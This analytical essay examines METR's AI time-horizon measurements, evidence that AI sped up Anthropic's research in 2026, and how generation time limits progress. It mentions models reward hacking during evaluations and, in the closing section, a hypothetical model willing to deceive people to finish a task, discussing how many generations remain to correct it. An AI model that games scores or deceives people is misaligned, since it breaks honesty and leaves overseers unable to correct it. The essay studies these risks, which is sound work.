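Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when its input is zero, which happens when t equals h. The model's time horizon, h, is therefore the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For 80% success, tasks have to be about four to six times shorter, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

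A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to each project. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

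The horizon of any one model is therefore quite uncertain, but the doubling time is less so. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, but if it raises them all by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

### From seven months to 3.6

On these tasks, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days).

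In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The long-run trend hardly changed, but growth since 2023 looked faster. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

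| Version of the test | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | Since 2019 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 update | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months |

The increase from 2.9 to 3.6 months in the last two rows is not good evidence that progress slowed in 2026, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The increase is nearly a quarter, and the January revision changed the doubling time by about as much without any change in AI. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. The revision changed some individual models' horizons by more, raising GPT-5's by 55% and lowering that of one version of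 GPT-4 by 57%.

The evidence for a speed-up since the early 2020s is stronger, though some of it also depends on the choice of tasks. METR originally tried fitting a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to results for models released up to March 2025, but an exponential with a constant doubling time fitted much better. Since then, the estimated doubling time has fallen by almost half, to three to four months, which is about how long the largest training runs take by outside estimates. This measure shows no barrier at that length so far, but the doubling time has only just reached it.

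### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR had too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them.

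Models' failure at designing evaluations affects how long it takes to train and assess a new model. If models could write good tests, developers could speed up assessment as AI improved, just as they can use better algorithms to shorten training. As long as people have to devise the tests, that work will speed up much less. Developers don't need METR's approval for every test they use internally, but they face the same difficulty in testing whether a model has better judgment.

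Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. All of these tasks were graded automatically, so the result may not extend to judging which research idea is worth pursuing.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a wider gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on tasks from their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measure were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June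 to October than METR's trend would predict.

If that difference in growth is real, capabilities on everyday research work double more slowly than every 3.6 months, and may still take much longer to double than a training run lasts. But four months is a short period, and Naam's comparison converts scores on a different index into time horizons, which adds another source of error. The internal data are a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as a week of ordinary research, but they are weaker evidence about the doubling time.

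### Errors in the human times

METR's curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It finds that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

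The best models crossed that range between GPT-4, in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. Their horizons probably grew faster in those years than their underlying ability did, which makes growth since 2023 look a little too fast. Comparing later growth with that inflated growth could also hide some acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend itself.

They also note that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. This problem is worst for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and in the November update the human times were mostly estimates.

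In the November reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that the horizons were much less certain than the doubling times, which barely changed. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Such errors affect the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the hard tasks would seem shorter than they are, and recent progress slower than it was.

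Errors could also run in the opposite direction. Writing for METR, one of the original study's main authors passes on a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that misjudging the length of the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose that over a year the best models progress from tasks with accurate times to longer tasks whose estimated times are double the true ones. The error would add one false doubling that year, so horizons that really doubled every 5.1 months would appear to double every 3.6.

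### Infinite time horizons

The same author mentions an argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons should start growing super-exponentially at some point. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, and a model that could do at least half of the tasks at every length would have no finite horizon.

That model need not be infinitely capable. Suppose one model's success rate levels off at 49% on very long tasks and another's at 51%. The first has a finite time horizon and the second an infinite one, although they are almost equally able. Ord's warning that measures of AI need not reach infinity together is especially relevant here, because a time horizon could become infinite while general intelligence improved only slightly, or become infinite on automatically graded software tasks while models remained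 poor at everything else.

A shrinking doubling time in METR's data could therefore mean either that AI research is speeding up or that models are approaching the point where longer tasks are no longer much harder for them. In the second case, horizons could double faster and faster even if each generation took as long as the last and improved some more basic ability by the same amount. METR's author warns that one forecasting model's date for the first AI able to automate coding can move between 2028 and 2050, depending on how this super-exponential growth works.

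### What it takes to run the tests

The original study used more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. In the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so about half gave a usable time. At that rate, getting four usable times for one 40-hour task would take about eight attempts, or 320 hours of skilled work if the failures lasted as long as the successes. Twenty such tasks would take 6,400 hours, about two and a half times the total for the original study.

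METR can employ several people at once, but each still needs a week to finish a week-long task. If horizons start at 40 hours and double every 3.6 months, they will reach 600 hours after about 14 months. Since 600 hours is about 3.6 months of full-time work, timing one person on a task of that length would take as long as horizons take to double. By the time METR had a result, the best models would probably be able to do tasks twice as long.

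This would delay the measurement of progress more than progress itself. METR only needs to time people once per task and can then reuse the task for every later model. Developers can also tell which of two models is better without knowing how long the tasks take people.

Testing a new model is much quicker. METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks and adjusts the software that gives it tools. It then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all. These attempts should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

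Much of the delay therefore comes from repairs and human checking rather than from the length of the tasks. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a model finishes a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight, and many attempts can run at once. Longer tasks will eventually make these runs take longer, but for now, reviewing results faster would probably save more time than shortening the runs.

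Two weeks is a small addition to the loop. As a rough guide, suppose AI's ability to do research grows in step with its time horizon, a better model's contribution currently takes three months to reach the next model, and capabilities double every 3.6 months. The delay equation used for Ord's analysis then gives a doubling time of about 3.8 months, up from 3.6, if the delay grows by two weeks.

### Whether developers waited

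Even that small slowdown occurs only if the developer waits until the test is over to use the new model in its own research. Evidence from 2026 suggests that outside testers fitted their tests around the developers' schedules.

In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find the upper limit of its abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to reveal one. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could complete, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident judgment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR published this preliminary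 result on 9 June as its pre-deployment evaluation, so Anthropic apparently did not wait for a fuller evaluation.

METR (2026) had reached its conclusions about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, by 23 September but didn't publish them until 9 November. A working version of the model therefore existed at least 47 days before the findings became public. METR's text also appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document describing a model's abilities and risks.

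METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. It relied partly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, which suggests that people inside the company had already been using the model. The published dates do not show when that use began, or whether Anthropic waited for its own safety tests first.

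Other developers have released models without a published time horizon. METR's results page at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models that lacked one. METR publishes its estimates only once a model is public, so someone may have tested these models before release, but a published horizon was not a condition of releasing them.

Safety testing could slow progress noticeably if a rule stopped companies from using a model internally before an outside assessment. With a 47-day wait, the same rough calculation gives a doubling time of about 4.2 months instead of 3.6, and annual growth of about 7-fold instead of about 10-fold. The wait would have to be much longer to bring progress close to a halt.

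### How hard a slowdown is to see

If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 5, time horizons would grow about 5.3-fold in a year instead of 10-fold. Starting from 40 hours, the best model's time horizon would reach about 210 hours instead of 400.

METR's estimates for single models are far less precise than that. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reported a 95% interval whose upper end was more than five times the central estimate. Even the earlier error margins, which METR's author puts at about a factor of two in each direction, would have been wide enough to hide the slowdown for a year.

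A trend fitted to many models is more precise than the estimate for any one model, because some errors cancel out and others affect all models equally. But even with nearly three years of data, METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. That range includes both 3.6 and 5 months.

The argument about training time implies instead that the doubling time will stop falling. If it stayed at 3.6 months for a year, horizons would grow 10-fold. If it kept falling steadily and reached 1.8 months by the end of the year, they would grow 28-fold. That 2.8-fold gap is larger, but the uncertainty about a single model's horizon could still hide it.

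The difference would be clear after a second year, when horizons would have grown about 100-fold if the doubling time had stayed the same and over 20,000-fold if it had halved each year. But it would be hard to find tasks long enough to measure either kind of growth. A 100-fold increase from 40 hours is 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and nobody could time people on such tasks quickly enough to keep up.

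METR's tests have fallen behind the best models before. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The longer tasks arrived in November, so for about six months METR had no reliable public way to measure the best models. At the current pace, time horizons would have more than tripled in that time.

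The Epoch Capabilities Index does not require timing people, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that its scores are harder to interpret than hours of human work. Its units are also arbitrary, so it has no natural doubling time to compare with the length of a training run.

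## Whether progress slowed in 2026: the measurements at Anthropic

At the start of 2026 there was a good case that AI progress would soon slow, for reasons unrelated to how long models take to train and assess. Time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed this pace to reinforcement learning, which companies had been scaling up from a small share of their computing power. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share, they could not increase it tenfold again. The post's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

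The 2026 half of that forecast looks wrong. METR's November update gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, practically the same as when the post appeared. It is too early to judge the 2027 half. According to the post, progress might instead speed up if models became useful enough to AI researchers. Its estimate was that time horizons of six months, expected in early 2028 if the pace held, would probably be enough to make a company's research about twice as fast. By November 2026 the best horizons were about a working week, and METR thought progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so that speedup seems to have come at a horizon about 25 times shorter.

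Specialists were also too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup either. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a mixed record. Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons, at 80% success, are over 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. If both are right, AI has sped up research a good deal but still cannot do long stretches of it alone.

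### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The main evidence on whether progress slowed is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gave the work the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

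METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A steady rise in the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa adds that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations METR offered for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

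METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The team ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

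*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant finding for the argument about training time, because a company about to run into a minimum generation time should have had such a bottleneck. It is also the finding that outsiders are least able to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

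Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of future models. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a list of what no longer slows Anthropic down would be very useful to a competitor. As further limits, METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period.

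A few months earlier, in August, Anthropic had been more cautious in public, reporting that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the claim was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

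### What a doubled pace means for the loop

Doubling the rate of progress on the index roughly corresponds to halving the doubling time of a measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon. Because doubling time depends on how long each generation takes and how much capability it adds, Anthropic must have shortened its generations, got more from each one, or both.

Suppose a generation of models takes four months and the doubling time fell from eight months to four. The gain per generation then had to rise from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2, which a company can plausibly manage without changing its training schedule. Halving the doubling time again would require a factor of 4, and halving it once more would require a factor of 16.

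The first halving is therefore the easiest, and all of the acceleration that METR measured could have happened with a loop of fixed length. The result is evidence against a limit at the old pace. It is much weaker evidence about whether a limit would take effect at two or four times the new pace, and METR's statement on bottlenecks covers only one year ahead.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

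Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. The argument has three steps, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

The first step is to separate algorithms from computing power, because Cotra measures capability by effective compute, and AI mostly speeds up only the algorithmic part. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth and training compute the other half, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

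The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate at which they find improvements. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Experiment compute and effective labour matter equally because their exponents are equal. If experiment compute keeps growing as before, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

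The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy improvements faster, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times, though it could be substantially more or less.

This "labour speed-up" is a demanding measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as the point where a company would be as happy to keep its AI as to lose it and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. A tenfold speed-up would be equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they could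 not divide the work as well.

Small changes to METR's estimate make a large difference to the result. Cotra works through only the case of a doubling. The other rows below apply the first two steps to other values in METR's range, with algorithms supplying between half and two-thirds of earlier growth.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
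| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The result also depends on the exponents. If labour's exponent were 0.55 instead of 0.5, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would become 3.5 to 7.4. If it were one-third, because experiments matter more, the range would be 8 to 27. Anyone who thinks a shortage of computing power severely limits research therefore has to either accept an even larger labour speed-up or doubt that AI caused the doubling.

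Cotra notes that 10 times is close to the roughly 12 times that Anthropic's staff report for themselves. This is weak support because the staff figure comes from informal emoji polls of employees on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff may also be reporting how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI rather than how much faster the research moves.

Scores also lag behind research, because an improvement affects a model's score only after it has been through training. The scores of October 2026 therefore mostly reflect work done months earlier. If the delay was three months, the calculation describes researchers up to about July, when they had weaker models to help them. The speed-up in October could be larger without yet showing in any score. For the same reason, Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within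 a year, holds only if the loop from research to better models is short or each generation brings large gains.

### Eight times the code

A separate estimate of the labour speed-up is based on researchers' output. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

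METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times the code might be worth, in a note whose conclusions others at METR dispute. Researchers also think, write, talk and wait for experiments. If coding took a share β of their time before AI, and AI multiplied the amount of code by M without helping with anything else, the same kind of Cobb-Douglas function gives a speed-up of

U = M^β

Kwa takes β to be one half, which gives √8, or about 2.8 times.

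The formula assumes that code can partly replace other kinds of work. Kwa finds that the speed-up stays between about 2.7 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well it does so. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, and an eightfold rise in output means each hour of coding became more than 20 times as productive. The time they save goes into other research. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and the same rise in output takes a smaller gain per hour.

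The quality of the code matters more. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.8 lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa adds that researchers now produce many things nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and that some may write code because it has become fun.

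Kwa's central estimate is that coding tools alone speed up labour by a factor of about 2.5. By Cotra's arithmetic, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.4. This matches METR's result with all developers included, and is well below METR's main estimate of 2.

The two estimates do not quite conflict, because Kwa's covers the second quarter and leaves out all help with tasks other than coding. If AI made that other work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. But reaching 6 to 9 would take a lot of help with thinking and planning, where AI has been weakest. The gap is a reason to suspect that some of the doubling came from something other than AI labour, or that the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range.

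Kwa also converts the labour speed-up into a faster pace of research, using a formula from Greenblatt in which computing power has an exponent of 0.45 and labour 0.55. A labour speed-up of 2.8 then makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires a speed-up of about 3.5. In July, Kwa thought labour might reach that level within a year or so. The formula also shows why scarce computing power had not yet stopped the acceleration. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by itself multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 a year.

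### Early automation or an explosion

METR's assessment moved Davidson strongly towards the view that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately towards the view that, once it does, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

The second depends on the strength of a feedback loop, which Davidson divides into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort (which also includes computing power for experiments), and more effort produces better models. An explosion with a fixed stock of chips requires the loop to be strong enough for each improvement to lead to a larger or faster one.

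Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than it seemed, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large increase in research labour.

The second stage also looks stronger. Some economists hold that labour and computing power are such poor substitutes that speeding up one alone achieves almost nothing. That extreme view is hard to maintain, because labour at Anthropic sped up while growth in computing power did not, and progress still roughly doubled. A milder version could still be true: researchers who work three times as fast may find enough chips for their experiments, but those who work 30 times as fast may not. Davidson always found this later shortage more plausible. Alternatively, the best new algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers who couldn't increase training compute would never find them.

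Davidson's estimate for the third stage rose only slightly. Some recent progress came from advances, such as reinforcement learning, that were easier than expected, so a given amount of effort achieved more. Someone who accepts that progress doubled but doubts that AI labour was responsible has to conclude that research effort is more productive than it seemed, which also makes the loop stronger.

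That trade-off is slightly too simple. Research productivity could have risen when a new method arrived and then fallen back, and a temporary rise doesn't strengthen the loop in the long run.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but does not settle the question. Even without further acceleration, fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast. None of the three stages has a stated duration. Training and assessment fall within the third, and all three stages could be strong even if the whole loop took six months.

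### A late arrival, or one large model

Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration don't require feedback from AI. One of the best is in a post that the blogger nostalgebraist wrote after METR's report, in a running thread of comments called *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Progress on the public version of the capability index became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI, which had the best models at the time. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of progress also doubled.

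Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't yet good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up OpenAI in 2024, it could have done the same for Anthropic a year later. Each company would then have accelerated once, rather than the whole frontier accelerating twice.

This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. It also fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, and METR's view that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but METR's reasons for that judgment are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, progress at Anthropic could slow when the gains from reinforcement learning run out, as was forecast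 at the start of the year.

The faster trend could also come from a single larger model that caused a one-time jump in scores and made the fitted line steeper. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, belonged to a larger class of models than Anthropic's previous best, the Opus line. It scored 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models on Anthropic's index. Opus 4.7, which followed it, was only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error.

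With so few models, the fitted rate depends heavily on where the line is allowed to bend. Anthropic's early analysis found an acceleration of 1.86 times with the bend at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times with the bend at Opus 4.6, the next model.

Mowshowitz concedes that a jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could explain the results for the public models alone. The best evidence against this explanation is that the newer, unreleased models in METR's data continue to rise along the faster trend, which a single jump would not produce. But the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by faster growth. dprkay redrew METR's chart this way and found a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for its help to affect later models, gave a rate 1.69 times the earlier one.

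On that reading, Anthropic got one large gain from Mythos, and the loop sped up by about two-thirds instead of doubling. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes it harder to believe that the jump came from size alone. However, dprkay suggests that METR's statement may refer only to the faster trend after Mythos.

Hiring is a simpler explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. That growth would explain a faster pace only if it had also sped up.

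The choice of benchmarks may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Anthropic's models are best at coding. Coding is also the most useful skill for speeding up AI research, so Todd would still watch Anthropic's index most closely.

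### How to recognise a slowdown caused by the loop

No clear slowdown appeared in 2026. One may well come in 2027, and people will then disagree about the cause, because several causes would have the same effect on the trend.

A shortage of computing power is the easiest to model. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker treat the time horizon as the product of training compute and better algorithms, and assume that companies find better algorithms by spending compute on research. Growth in time horizons is then proportional to growth in compute. Historically, both grew three- to fourfold a year. If growth in compute fell from 3.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, their model implies the doubling time for horizons would lengthen from 6.6 to 10.5 months, even if every generation took as long as before.

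The events of 2026 fit this model poorly, since progress at Anthropic sped up while training compute grew no faster than before. The proportion may still hold over longer periods. The model does make a distinct prediction that a company slowed by a lack of compute should speed up again when it gets more chips.

If easy gains have run out, additional chips and researchers will each achieve less than they used to, and shortening the training run won't help much, because few improvements are waiting to go into the next model. If the tests are saturated instead, scores flatten while progress continues, and a new set of harder tasks would reveal that progress. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

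| Cause of the slowdown | Generation time | What would restore the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Unchanged, or longer if runs wait for chips | More chips |
| Easy gains used up | Need not change | A new source of improvements |
| Saturated test | Need not change | Harder tests, since only the score has slowed |
| Loop at its minimum length | Stuck at its minimum | Faster training or assessment |

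Only the loop explanation predicts that generation time will stay the same and extra labour and computing power will stop helping while researchers still have good ideas. A company that has run out of ideas may look similar from outside, but people inside can easily tell the difference from the list of improvements that worked in small experiments and await the next training run. That list will be growing if the loop is the cause and short if ideas have run out.

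"Stop helping" is also a slight exaggeration. With a fixed delay, more productive research still shortens the doubling time, but each further halving takes a larger increase in productivity. If the loop causes a slowdown, the pace of progress should therefore level off while AI's contribution to research keeps rising steeply. The loop can be responsible for a longer doubling time only if generations are taking longer too.

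There is a faint hint of such a pattern in the Anthropic data. According to Kwa's note, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Capability scores over the same months fit a straight line reasonably well, so code per person more than tripled without an obvious further acceleration in the scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly reports that the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments, but that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up because research has many other bottlenecks.

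Training delays could explain this pattern, but so could Cotra's point that harder ideas need more and more labour, or Kwa's that much of the extra code is worth little. The pattern also may not exist, because dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old rate, which would mean the scores did accelerate during the year. The error margins are too wide to rule out either possibility.

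### What the laboratories publish

No leading laboratory appears to publish the decisive number, the generation time. OpenAI discloses the most about its research. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) has sections on how much staff use agents, what this costs compared with human labour, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how OpenAI's models score on a capability index. No section covers how long a generation takes. Naam praises OpenAI and Google for releasing data on real work and criticises Anthropic for publishing less.

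The nearest substitute is the date, given in METR's assessment, when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. This is more useful than a public release date, but it marks only the start of the loop. Outsiders can only guess when the resulting research reached a better model. dprkay, for example, guesses that an improvement to pretraining takes three to six months to show up. Ord proposes making companies report their generation times, which would supply the missing date.

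## How many chances there are to correct one leading system

The time between generations matters for safety as well as forecasting. Suppose one company's models pull well ahead of everyone else's, and each model does most of the work of building the next. If these models have a dangerous fault, such as a willingness to deceive people in order to finish a task, someone has to notice it, repair it and check the repair before the models become too capable for anyone to correct. A long loop leaves more time between models, but whether that helps depends on how much each model improves on the last.

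### Months and generations

People outside the company mainly need calendar time. However fast the models are improving, a testing institute needs weeks to design and run an experiment, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. The company's own researchers also need successive generations of models, because each one lets them check whether a repair still works on a somewhat more capable system before the next one makes failures more serious.

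Suppose nobody could correct the models once their capability had doubled six more times. Six is an arbitrary number, since nobody knows where such a point lies. On METR's measure, six doublings would move the best models from tasks that take people a working week to tasks that take them about 15 months.

Suppose also that a generation takes three months and allows one full check, in which researchers look for faults, change the training and test the result. If capabilities double every three months, the six doublings take 18 months and the company builds six generations, each twice as capable as the last. If they double every month instead, the six doublings take six months and the company builds only two generations, each eight times as capable as the last.

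In general, n doublings take nD months, where D is the doubling time. Dividing by the generation time T gives the number of generations. Since D = T / log₂(g), where g is the gain per generation,

number of generations = nD / T = n / log₂(g)

T cancels out, so the number of generations depends only on how far capability has to rise and how much each generation raises it.

| Generation time (T), months | Doubling time (D), months | Gain per generation (g) | Time for six doublings, months | Generations |
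|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

If each generation still brings only one doubling, lengthening the loop from three months to six gives outsiders three years instead of 18 months over six doublings, and the number of generations stays at six. But if each new model also includes everything researchers find during the longer wait, it will be four times as capable as the last, and the six doublings will still take 18 months. Outsiders then get no extra time, and they can check only three generations instead of six.

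Something similar may have happened at Anthropic as its progress sped up. If each generation takes four months and the doubling time falls from eight months to four, six doublings take two years instead of four, which leaves time for six generations instead of 12.

A very short loop causes a different problem, because repairing a fault can take longer than building the next model. If generations and capability doublings both take a month, the company builds six models in six months. But if it takes three months to understand and repair a fault, the company can complete only two repairs one after the other in that time, and each will be ready three generations after the model in which the fault was found.

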